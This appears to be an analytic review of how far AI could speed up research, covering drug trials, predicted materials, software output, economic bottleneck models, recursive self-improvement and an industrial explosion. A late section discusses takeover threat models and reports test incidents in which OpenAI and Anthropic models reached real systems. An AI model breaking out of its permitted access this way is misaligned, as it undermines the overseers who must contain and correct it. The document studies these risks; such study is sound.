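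AI could also raise the share of drugs that pass their trials. Jayatunga and colleagues reviewed drugs from more than 100 companies built around AI, with results through 2023. The table compares their counts, as reported in *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, with industry figures.

| Stage | AI-discovered drugs | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phase I: is it safe? | 21 of 24 passed (87.5%) | 40–65% |
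| Phase II: does it seem to help patients? | 4 of 10 passed (40%) | 29–40%, depending on the source |
| Full approval in the United States | None by October 2026 | About 7.9% of drugs that enter phase I |

Success in phase I depends mostly on the molecule, and success in phase II on whether the company chose the right target. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* infers that AI is good at making well-behaved molecules but doesn't yet reduce the uncertainty about the biology. This is plausible, but with only four successes in ten trials, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 17% to 69%. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* uses the lower industry average of 29%, so the same four successes look like an improvement.

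The phase I result may also make AI drug discovery look better than it is. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an objection by Bender and colleagues that most AI companies work on well-understood diseases and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies use the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supplied many of the results themselves.

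If the improvement is real, and phase I success rises from about half to 87.5% while nothing else changes, about 14% of drugs entering phase I would win approval instead of 7.9%. A company would need about seven candidates for each approved drug instead of 13, but each trial would take as long as before.

Amodei thinks better drugs would also shorten the trials. Many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, and the number of patients needed to detect an effect falls with the square of its size. A drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. This would help less with a disease that develops over decades, because researchers would still have to follow patients long enough to see a difference.

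The most advanced candidates are now in late trials or under review. *Redefining drug discovery* describes a trial of 71 patients in which rentosertib improved lung function more at higher doses. Insilico registered a phase III trial with 320 patients in July 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026*. Other candidates have disappointed, including Recursion Pharmaceuticals' REC-994, which showed limited efficacy, according to *AI in Drug Discovery*.

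Zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis, is further along. Takeda has tested it on nearly 3,000 patients and expects a decision from the US regulator in early 2027. Its designers used physical simulation as well as machine learning, and they chose a protein that another company was already targeting, so people will probably disagree about how much credit AI deserves even if the regulator approves the drug.

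### Predicted materials and robot laboratories

Machine learning has also made it easier to predict new materials. In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystals, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising. Other laboratories had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. But in 2024 the chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the list and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful.

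At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory described the A-Lab, where robots mix powders, heat them and examine the products with X-rays. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. At that pace, one laboratory would take about 300 years to try all 380,000 of GNoME's promising crystals.

Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then re-examined the A-Lab's data and concluded that the lab had made no new materials. The main problem was that the predictions assume each element has its own places in the crystal. In many real materials, two metals share the same places at random, and the X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions can look much the same. The A-Lab's software had apparently misidentified known, disordered materials as new, ordered ones. The Berkeley team replied that it had aimed to show that a laboratory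 could run itself.

Something similar happened with MatterGen, a Microsoft program that proposes crystals with requested properties. In January 2025 its developers reported making one, an oxide of tantalum and chromium, whose resistance to compression was within 20% of the target. But its metal atoms were disordered, and a critic pointed out that chemists had described the disordered compound in 1972. There seems to be no agreed count of predicted materials that laboratories have made and confirmed as new, but the number is certainly a tiny fraction of the predictions.

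Robot laboratories do better when the result is easy to measure. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 designed the experiments. Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells, and cut the cost of making it by 40% compared with the best earlier method. The robots could test thousands of mixtures in a round, so the time depended more on the number of rounds than on the number of mixtures.

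### Software

Programmers don't need to grow cells or heat powders, so easier design should help them most. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who started using AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools.

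| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%, but the two figures don't cover quite the same tools. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers did not estimate how the most autonomous agents affect releases, because those agents cannot release software directly. Excluding those agents, commits rose by 140%, still far more than 30%.

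Demirer and colleagues think people slow the later steps because they still have to review, test and launch the software. This is probably much of the explanation, but AI may also write longer code than a person would for the same job, and each release may contain more improvements than before. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, and their study didn't cover much of the software companies write for their own use.

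It also tracked four app stores. Releases of new apps have risen since mid-2025, sharply in two of the stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. People also have limited time to spend on apps, which better programming doesn't increase.

### What today's records miss

Reviewing code is slow mainly because people do it, and a sufficiently reliable AI could take it over. Something like this happened in chess. In the early 2000s a good player working with a program could beat the program alone. Programs then improved until the human partner added almost nothing. Anyone measuring these partnerships in 2005 would have found human judgement valuable, but could not have told from the results how long that would last.

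The 30% figure for releases is therefore weak evidence about a superintelligence that could do every step itself. The drug trials are better evidence, because some of their delay comes from the disease. A better designer can't speed up the scarring in a patient's lungs, though it might shorten the wait by finding an early sign of it.

A historical list of late discoveries includes only those that somebody eventually made. It leaves out the ones that are possible today but that everyone has missed, and a superintelligence might have its greatest advantage in finding those. A field can also seem to lack trials because few people use an existing, cheaper way to run them. For example, Francis Wenham built a wind tunnel in Britain in 1871, 30 years before the Wrights built theirs.

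If an AI understood disease much better than biologists do, its drugs should pass phase II trials much more often, so the phase II success rate would be a good place to look for a change in medicine. Distinguishing a true rate of 60% from one of 40% would take about 50 completed trials, five times as many as Jayatunga and colleagues had.

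## Economic models of how far more intelligence speeds research

Programmers with AI tools write far more code but release only slightly more software, because AI has sped up some steps of the work much more than others. Economists have built models to calculate how much a whole project gains in such cases. The models show how much the gain from a superintelligence would depend on which steps it could take over, but they can't identify those steps.

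### Research as a list of tasks

Jones treats research as a long list of tasks, such as choosing a question, growing cells and analysing the results. People can do all of them and machines can do some. The machines include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI. A laboratory has a fixed budget and gives each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper.

The model then needs a rule for turning output on separate tasks into progress on the whole project. If r₁, r₂, ... rₙ are the outputs on n equally important tasks, the pace of progress is proportional to

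[(r₁^θ + r₂^θ + ... + rₙ^θ)/n]^(1/θ),

which is a kind of average. The parameter θ sets how much the slowest tasks hold back the rest, and a lower θ means stronger bottlenecks. Suppose a project has two tasks, each with an output of 1, and a new machine does one of them a million times better.

| θ | Kind of average | Pace with the new machine (1 before) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary | About 500,000 |
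| Close to 0 | Geometric | About 1,000 |
| −1 | Harmonic | Just under 2 |
| Minus infinity | The slowest task alone | 1 |

Jones assumes that θ is below zero, and most of his examples use −1, which gives the harmonic average. This is the right average for tasks done one after another. If a project needs a week of calculation and then a week of experiments, making the calculation instant halves the total time, and no further improvement in calculation can shorten it. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law.

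### Infinitely good machines

About two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries goes to wages, so Jones usually sets the machines' share at one-third. He then supposes that machines become infinitely productive at every task they already do. With θ = −1, progress is (2/3)^−2 = 2.25 times as fast.

The exponent is −2 because the laboratory gains in two ways. If it has divided its budget well, human tasks take two-thirds of the time and two-thirds of the money. Once the machine tasks take no time, the work goes 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can also move its machine budget to human work, which pays for 1.5 times as much of it as before. The combined gain is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. For other values of θ, the multiple is (1 − s)^((1−θ)/θ), where s is the machines' share of spending.

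Even this overstates AI's effect, because much of the non-wage spending goes on buildings, materials and instruments. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, five-sixths of the original work is left and the multiple is (5/6)^−2, or 1.44. That is a small gain from infinite intelligence, but applied to the whole economy it would raise productivity growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%. Jones calculates that living standards would then rise about 50-fold over 150 years.

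The multiples become much larger if AI also takes over work that people do now.

| Tasks on which machines become infinitely productive | Original work left | Progress speeds up by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| All of the tasks machines already do | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| All of those and 25% of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| All of those and 90% of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

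The 225-fold speedup assumes that telescopes and centrifuges, as well as AI, become infinitely productive. If half of the machine tasks stay as they are, the work left is 1/6 + 1/15, or 7/30, and progress speeds up only about 18 times. Replacing every human researcher with an infinitely capable AI would raise this to 36 times. In a field that depends on slow instruments, most of the 225-fold speedup therefore comes from improving the instruments, which is an engineering problem.

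### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

In this model, Amodei's "marginal returns to intelligence" fall quickly if machines keep doing the same set of tasks. With θ = −1 and a machine share of one third, machines that are ten times as productive make progress 1.7 times as fast. Making them 100 times as productive raises that to 2.04 times, and no further improvement can raise it above 2.25. By then, nearly all the remaining delay is in tasks that the machines don't do.

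Jones also calculates what would speed research up tenfold. No level of machine productivity is enough until AI has taken over roughly half of the human tasks. If AI does 60% of them, machines must become about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it does 80%, about ten times. Raising AI's share of human tasks from 60% to 80% therefore helps as much as a further tenfold increase in machine productivity.

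Breadth alone also isn't enough. If machines already do half of all tasks, having them take over the rest at the same average skill would speed up progress only 2.25 times. The largest gains need both breadth and skill, but a system that is already brilliant gains most from doing more kinds of work.

A superintelligence would have this breadth in pure mathematics, but in a biology laboratory it would also need a way to do physical work. A robot that could keep cell cultures free of contamination might then speed up research more than a further improvement in reasoning would.

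### How economists estimated θ

The value −1 comes mainly from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which covered hundreds of scientific and technological fields. For each field, they estimated the θ that best fit how research results varied with the people who did the work. It was below zero in every field, and about −1 in the median field. A value of −1 means that weak team members lower the results more than strong ones raise them.

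This is good evidence that research has bottlenecks, but it may not carry over to AI. The study compared people with each other, and the differences in ability between them are far smaller than those between people and a superintelligence might be. Extrapolating from these differences to infinitely good machines also assumes that θ stays constant over that whole range. And a weak co-author may harm a paper in ways that slow lab equipment doesn't.

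The result is very sensitive to θ. Making machines infinitely productive at the tasks they already do speeds up progress by a factor of 1.8 if θ is −2, 3.4 if it is −1/2, and about 86 if it is −0.1. A modest statistical error in estimating θ could therefore change the predicted gain from small to enormous.

Jones offers a second argument for a low θ. Inverting the matrix for one large statistical analysis by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economists don't understand the economy millions of times better. This is true, but it doesn't rule out a θ close to zero. Suppose calculation is 1% of the work and becomes a billion times faster. With a geometric average, progress speeds up by (10⁹)^0.01, or 1.23 times. Speeding up 1% of the work has little effect under either average, so the example doesn't show what would happen if AI took over most of it.

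The model's fixed list of tasks may be a bigger problem. The Wright brothers got faster by replacing a yearly trial of a full-sized glider with a few minutes in a wind tunnel, and no increase in their productivity at glider trials would have sped them up as much. Jones's formula can describe their research before or after such a change, but it doesn't include the ability to find a way to remove a task from the list.

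### Faster thinking or fewer rounds

To see how much that cleverness could help, suppose a laboratory looks for a better catalyst in ten rounds. Each round takes 30 days of testing, followed by 20 days in which the chemists study the results and decide what to test next. Every round depends on the one before, so the project takes 10 × (30 + 20) = 500 days.

| Who plans the tests | Rounds | Testing per round | Thinking per round | Total |
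| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human chemists | 10 | 30 days | 20 days | 500 days |
| An AI with the same judgement, thinking 100 times as fast | 10 | 30 days | 0.2 days | 302 days |
| People with better judgement | 3 | 30 days | 20 days | 150 days |
| An AI with better judgement, thinking 100 times as fast | 3 | 30 days | 0.2 days | About 91 days |

Thinking 100 times faster saves less than half the time, and even instant thinking would leave 300 days of tests. A team that thought at human speed but needed only three rounds would finish in half the time the fast thinker takes. An AI with both advantages would take 91 days, nearly all of them spent on testing, so only better judgement or quicker tests could help further.

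This example was chosen to favour judgement. If each test took one day, people would need 210 days for ten rounds. Thinking 100 times faster would cut that to 12 days, while doing only three rounds at human speed would cut it to 63 days. Speed therefore matters more than judgement in fields with quick tests, such as software, but less where tests are slow.

Nobody knows how many rounds better judgement could save in a real laboratory. Some rounds are avoidable mistakes, such as testing a material ruled out in an old paper. Others supply a measurement nobody could have guessed. If seven of the ten rounds are avoidable, the project could take 91 days, but if only two are, even the AI would need about 242.

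### Intelligence saturation

Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, argue that physical inputs put a cap on what intelligence can add. Konrad Kording is a neuroscientist and Ioana Marinescu a labour economist. They divide the economy into an intelligence sector, which covers work that people could do remotely, and a physical sector, where somebody or something has to be present. Surgery counts as physical, however much thought it takes. Total output is

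Y = [τP^ρ + (1 − τ)I^ρ]^(1/ρ),

where P is the output of the physical sector, I the output of the intelligence sector, and τ the weight of the physical one. This is the same kind of average as Jones's, with ρ in place of θ. If ρ is below zero and P stays fixed, Y can never exceed τ^(1/ρ) × P, no matter how large I becomes. This is what they mean by intelligence saturation.

Their main value for ρ is −2/3. If P and I both start at 1 and have equal weight, doubling I raises output by 36%. Ten times as much intelligence gives 2.1 times the output, 100 times as much gives 2.6, and an infinite amount gives 2.8.

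*Intelligence saturation*, by Kording, explains the idea with baseball. A batter with an infinitely good brain would still miss some balls, because his arms can move only so fast. Kording's medical example is closer to research. New cures need trials on human subjects, and the supply of subjects grows slowly.

The size of the cap is largely a guess because nobody has measured ρ directly. Kording and Marinescu instead borrowed a figure for how easily American manufacturers can replace workers with equipment. If physical and intelligence work could replace each other easily enough that ρ was above zero, there would be no cap.

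Their other evidence is mostly indirect. They point out that the highest earners score slightly lower on cognitive tests than people who earn slightly less, and that a study of gifted children rejected two future Nobel Prize winners because their IQs were too low. This shows that test scores poorly measure what makes people succeed, but a superintelligence would be better than people at far more than IQ tests. They also note that information technology never added more than about one percentage point a year to economic growth, even as computing power doubled about every two years. This suggests a bottleneck, but the computers of the 1990s could do only a small part of the thinking, so the bottleneck may have been human thought rather than anything physical.

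The most important assumption for engineering is that technology in the physical sector stays the same. Kording and Marinescu make this assumption by fixing the factor for the productivity of physical inputs at 1 in their full equation. Their cap therefore applies to the best possible use of existing equipment. An engineer who designs a machine that makes five times as much from the same steel raises the cap fivefold. Kording and Marinescu thus assume an answer to the question at issue, which is whether a superintelligence could keep making such improvements.

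New machines still take time to spread. The capital that American businesses use grew by about 3.4% a year between 1987 and 2024, fast enough to double in about 21 years. A reader of Kording's post objected that robots may now be limited more by their intelligence than by their hardware. If so, better software could quickly increase the physical output of idle or clumsy robots without new machines, though not that of a factory already running at full speed.

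### Software research on fixed hardware

Software research needs no cell cultures or steel, so AI might speed it up without running into this cap. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that once AI can do all the work of improving AI, progress could keep accelerating even without more chips.

It illustrates this with a toy example. One AI writes one paper a month on how to run AI more efficiently. After two papers, the same computers can run two copies of the AI, which together write two papers a month. But the easiest discoveries come first, so each doubling of efficiency needs more papers than the last.

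If the next two doublings need 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If they need only 3 and 4.5 papers, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. If this second pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within eight months, so it must break down at some point, though many doublings could happen first.

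Forethought uses r for the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. A study by Epoch AI gave a central estimate of 1.4 for image-recognition programs, with a plausible range from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate for computer chess was 0.8.

Forethought raised its estimate of r for AI to between 1 and 4, because the studies counted gains in efficiency but missed many new abilities. It then cut the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and the AI researchers in this scenario would not. If the first doubling takes 30 days and r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and software is eight times as good after seven months. If r is 2, each doubling takes about 71% as long as the last, and the model's measure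 of software quality becomes infinite after about 102 days. The evidence does not show which end of the range is more accurate.

### Computing power as the laboratory

AI researchers test most of their ideas by training models, so they need computing power to run experiments. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

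Forethought suggests several ways round a shortage of computing power. As software becomes more efficient, the same chips can run more experiments. Researchers can also test ideas on small models and predict how large ones will behave. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. As in the catalyst example, better judgement could also save tests. Large numbers of automated researchers could check experiments for bugs before running them, and stop each one as soon as the result was clear.

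Small experiments are a good substitute for large ones only if an idea that helps a small model also helps a large one, and vice versa. Cunningham and colleagues report research by Hans Gundlach and others suggesting that ideas often don't carry over between sizes. Better algorithms reduced the computing power needed to train a model about 1.5-fold a year for small models, but 2.5-fold a year for the largest. If the best ideas work only at large scale, researchers with a fixed set of chips would eventually run out of ideas they could use. But the gap could also exist because companies were building ever larger models, so their researchers had little reason to look for ideas that would help small ones.

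Training also takes time, and the largest models have needed months. If every doubling had to wait for a two-month training run, progress could not accelerate endlessly, but six doublings, or a 64-fold improvement, would still be possible each year. Forethought suggests using part of each gain in efficiency to shorten the next run. A 30-fold gain, for example, could allow developers to train a model with ten times as much effective computing power in a third of the time. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) includes this delay in its equations, so the pace depends on both the size of an improvement and how long it takes to make researchers more productive.

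Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, drop the assumption of fixed hardware. In their model, economic growth eventually accelerates without limit if

0.5a + y + s + 5h > 1,

where a is the share of tasks that AI does in general research, y its share in producing goods and services, s its share in software research and h its share in chip research. Chip research has by far the largest weight because it has paid off so well in the past. If AI did 20% of the tasks in chip research and nothing else, it would reach the threshold. So would doing a little over 13% of the tasks in all four areas.

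These thresholds seem very low beside Jones's results, mainly because the two models combine tasks differently. Davidson and colleagues use a geometric average, in which enough progress on some tasks can make up for any lack of progress on others. With θ = −1, the 87% of tasks that people still did would limit overall progress. Davidson and colleagues' condition also doesn't show when the acceleration would start to matter, and new chip factories take years to build.

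### Has AI research begun to speed itself up?

Economists' most direct test of the software argument so far is a rough calculation by Cunningham and colleagues. They ask whether AI progress would now accelerate without more human researchers or chips. In their loop, better models speed up research, which produces more efficient algorithms, which lead to better models. The loop sustains itself if the product of three numbers exceeds 1.

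The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, which gives 1. The second is the effect of algorithms on capability, which the team measures with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many tests of AI. Making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The third is how much each extra point increases research effort, for which the team has almost no direct evidence. But it can calculate that the value needed is 1/6.5, or about 15% per point.

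It then compared this with what Anthropic's engineers say about their own work. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave programmers no clear benefit. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold gain, the upper end of what technical workers reported in another survey, would be only about 4% per point.

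This conclusion could easily be wrong, partly because 9% is an average over more than a year, and the recent figure may be higher. Suppose the first 12 points made engineers 1.5 times as productive and the last four accounted for the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those last four points would then have added about 28%, well above the threshold. The team says the return per point is probably rising.

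The threshold also depends on how fast algorithms are improving. One of the estimates the team lists is tenfold a year, not threefold. Using that figure cuts the threshold from 15% to about 7%, which is below the 9% from the survey. In a METR note (2026), Cunningham and another of the economists, who both work at the AI-testing organisation, call the calculation "very loose" and write that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

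Most of the other figures that AI companies have published measure activity. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which reports that the lines of code each engineer merges per day have risen eightfold since 2024. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months. That growth suggests that OpenAI finds the AI useful, but it doesn't show how much sooner the company's next model will be ready.

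In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure is Anthropic's own, based on ratings by its own models, and people still supervise the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that more participation by AI does not by itself demonstrate sustained self-improvement.

Jones's formula gives a rough estimate of how much Claude might speed up research by doing 26% of the human tasks. If Claude did them instantly and at no cost while everything else stayed the same, and wages were two-thirds of spending, about 83% of the original work would remain. With θ = −1, research would then go 1.46 times as fast. Supervision and the cost of running Claude would reduce the speedup. A θ closer to zero would increase it, as would any help Claude gave with the other 74% of tasks.

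Companies could replace much of this guesswork by randomly assigning some research teams a new model and others the previous one, then comparing how much each group improves the company's algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues call for such a trial. They also want to know how much companies spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research, because outsiders can't currently tell which is in short supply.

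Even if AI speeds up its own improvement, it might not become a better engineer. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that are useful in the rest of the economy. An AI can make millions of attempts at speeding up code, but not at making a battery that lasts ten years. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, with rapid progress in mathematics and software and slow progress in messier fields. But they also describe how narrow gains could lead to broad ones. An AI that was only trying to improve its algorithms might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which is what a battery designer most needs.

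## What the answer implies for the speed and reach of AI's effects

Even an AI that could improve its own software very quickly would need laboratories to test its medicines and factories to build its machines. Forecasts of its effects therefore depend on assumptions about design, experiment and construction, so people who agree about how capable AI will become can still disagree by decades about when it will change daily life.

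*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (Ramani and Wang, 2023) collects reasons to expect AI to matter about as much as the internet did. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that physical output could double roughly every year once AI can do people's cognitive work. The table compares their assumptions with those of Yudkowsky and Soares, Amodei, and Narayanan and Kapoor.

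| Writers | Design | Experiment | Construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Can far surpass human ability | May need very little | Fast, with machines the AI designs |
| Amodei | Far better than today's | Sets much of the pace, but laboratories can run many experiments at once | Matters less for medicines than trials and regulation |
| Ramani and Wang | Improves much faster in some fields than in others | Slow wherever it involves the physical world | Robotics, law and politics hold it back |
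| Narayanan and Kapoor | People with AI tools will usually do about as well as AI | Slow where mistakes are costly | New products take decades to spread |
| Binder | Needs no new science | Needs no new research | Robots build robots |

### How much time people would have to react

Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect the limits on AI to lie close to the human range. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they point out that human intelligence also has many limits but still took people to the moon.

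This seems right, but it shows only that a large gap is possible. The book concludes that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, which also requires the gap to open before people can correct their mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an early period, when engineers can still change the AI, and a later one, when it would win any conflict. Safety methods developed in the early period would have to work in the later one on the first try. If an AI could develop powerful nanomachines with hardly any experiments, very little time might separate the two periods.

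In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), who founded the AI company Mechanize and so have an interest in the answer, deny that there is a sharp line. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but could not conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar period of partial power, in which people could notice problems and fix them, as they did with cars and planes. They also say that language models became much easier to control between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because OpenAI released them, saw what went wrong and fixed it.

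Yudkowsky and Soares have compared AIs to captive dragons, which would kill their keepers once fully grown, however slowly they grew. Barnett and colleagues reply that nobody can learn anything from dragons, since none exist. But the worry that slow growth won't prevent the harm doesn't depend on the analogy. Trial and error works when a fault appears while it can still do little harm, and some faults might appear only once an AI is strong enough to benefit from them.

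Recent incidents partly support both sides. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports several cases in which OpenAI and Anthropic models reached real systems during testing. People noticed and could respond, as Barnett and colleagues would expect. But much weaker models could not have broken into anything, so years of testing them would not have revealed the problem.

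### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei predicts that once powerful AI exists, it will let biologists achieve in 5 to 10 years what would otherwise have taken 50 to 100. He is forecasting how fast biology will advance after that point, not when powerful AI will arrive. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* calls the vision inspiring.

He bases the tenfold speedup on a guess that smarter scientists could make hundreds of additional discoveries, and that many of these, perhaps most, don't depend on one another. He is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one. He therefore thinks AI could more easily increase what biologists achieve in a decade than help them achieve the same amount in less time.

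The forecast therefore depends on how many discoveries must wait for earlier ones. Suppose a century of biology contains 100 major discoveries and each needs two years of experiments. If they form 20 separate chains of five, where each discovery requires the one before it, enough laboratories could make all of them in ten years. If they form five chains of 20, the work takes 40 years, however many laboratories there are. Nobody has mapped these chains for past discoveries, let alone future ones.

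Patients would also have to wait for trials. If clinical development still took eight years, a drug designed halfway through Amodei's decade would reach patients after the decade ended. He expects trials to get faster, and the first Covid-19 vaccines took less than a year. But so many people were catching the virus that researchers could soon compare infections among vaccinated and unvaccinated volunteers. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia would have to wait much longer for enough cases.

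The political scientist Henry Farrell, on his blog Programmable Mutter, mentions bottlenecks as one reply to Amodei and cites Ramani and Wang. His main objection is that language models only imitate reasoning. If he is right, AI of the kind Amodei describes may not arrive soon, but this would not show that progress in biology would be slow if such AI did arrive.

### Slow steps and slow customers

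Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only think-pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double in size, because think-pieces can't substitute for buildings. Jones's harmonic average gives almost the same result, growth by a factor of 1.98.

This result depends on construction staying as slow as it is now. Ramani and Wang give several reasons why it might. Robots have lagged far behind language models, and skilled workers have never written down much of what they know. Politics can also block a machine that already works. London Underground drivers earn close to twice the national median, although technology that could at least partly replace them has existed for decades.

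Their economic argument has held up better than some of their technical evidence. In 2023 they saw OpenAI's decision not to train GPT-5 for some time as a possible sign that making models larger was no longer worthwhile, but OpenAI released GPT-5 two years later. The best reply to the economic argument is that AI might speed up the slow steps too. For example, a robot that could lay bricks would help with construction, but it wouldn't shorten the wait for planning permission.

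In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on how long customers take to adapt to a new technology. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, which they had to learn to do by experiment. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that use made up at most 3.5% of working hours.

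Narayanan and Kapoor also compare AlphaZero with self-driving cars, which both learned from practice. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person within a few hours because it could play against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because each round of road tests had to be safe enough to justify a larger one.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very rapid progress, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours. If so, the two decades mainly reflect how poorly AI has learned from experience, and a better learner might need far less time. This reply is strong for driving but weaker for drugs, because no one has ever had a quick way to learn whether a drug is safe over ten years.

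The AI Futures Project argues that the boldest users will determine how fast AI is adopted, and that the most important of these are AI companies, governments and armed forces. An army could come to rely on AI in two years even if hospitals took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis.

Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is not normal technology* predicts that both claims will prove wrong. If AI persuaded people to give a small bonus to charity, that would not refute the claim about persuasion, because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, people often donate willingly. Even if both claims hold, a limit on how well AI can forecast elections implies nothing about how far batteries can be improved.

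### Robots that build robots

AI could also transform the economy without designing anything beyond human ability. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that machines able to make more of themselves would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions. Automating research would speed up this growth but might not be enough to cause it alone.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought describe how this might happen in three stages. AI first directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years. Robot factories then build more robot factories, at first doubling about once a year. Nanotechnology comes last and shortens the doubling time further.

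Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, has calculated how fast the robot stage could go. He used US government tables for 2017 that record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. He replaced workers with robots and chips, which the industries also have to make, and asked how fast the whole system could grow if it reinvested all its output. It would double about once a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. If people consumed half the output, the system would double every 20 months.

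Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four-fifths of what it produces, and there would be no workers for extra factories. Robots would supply that labor. A $30,000 robot that replaced workers paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks of continuous work.

The first doubling would take longer, because few robots exist now. In Binder's model, electricity generation doubles in about four years and again in two more. In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, he allows producers to change their methods to suit robots, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months.

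The argument assumes that an AI able to do any remote job could also do nearly any physical job through a machine. Binder points out that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled work when they are controlled well. This supports the assumption, but people used such arms only where nobody could safely go, so it doesn't show that robots could do thousands of ordinary jobs cheaply.

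Binder argues that if robots can do all but one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can do that one, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. But this assumes that the freed workers can learn the task. If training takes ten years, the task could slow an economy that doubles every year.

Raw materials might also run short. A commenter on *The AI industrial explosion part 1* estimated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy produces. Binder responds to such worries by arguing that mining is only about 1% of output, so even large cost increases would slow growth little. The 1% figure becomes less reliable the longer growth continues, since ten doublings would make the economy 1,024 times larger.

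A reader who reposted Moorhouse's (2026) interview with Binder concluded that the calculations show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. This is fair, since a table of what industries buy can't show whether governments would permit such an economy.

Physical construction would also limit how explosive the growth could be. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date only if the time for each cycle of the feedback loop quickly approaches zero. Builders usually allow concrete about four weeks to reach its design strength, and that is only one step in building a robot factory. Growth could still be very fast. If output doubled every year, it would be 16 times as large after four years.

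### What current forecasts measure

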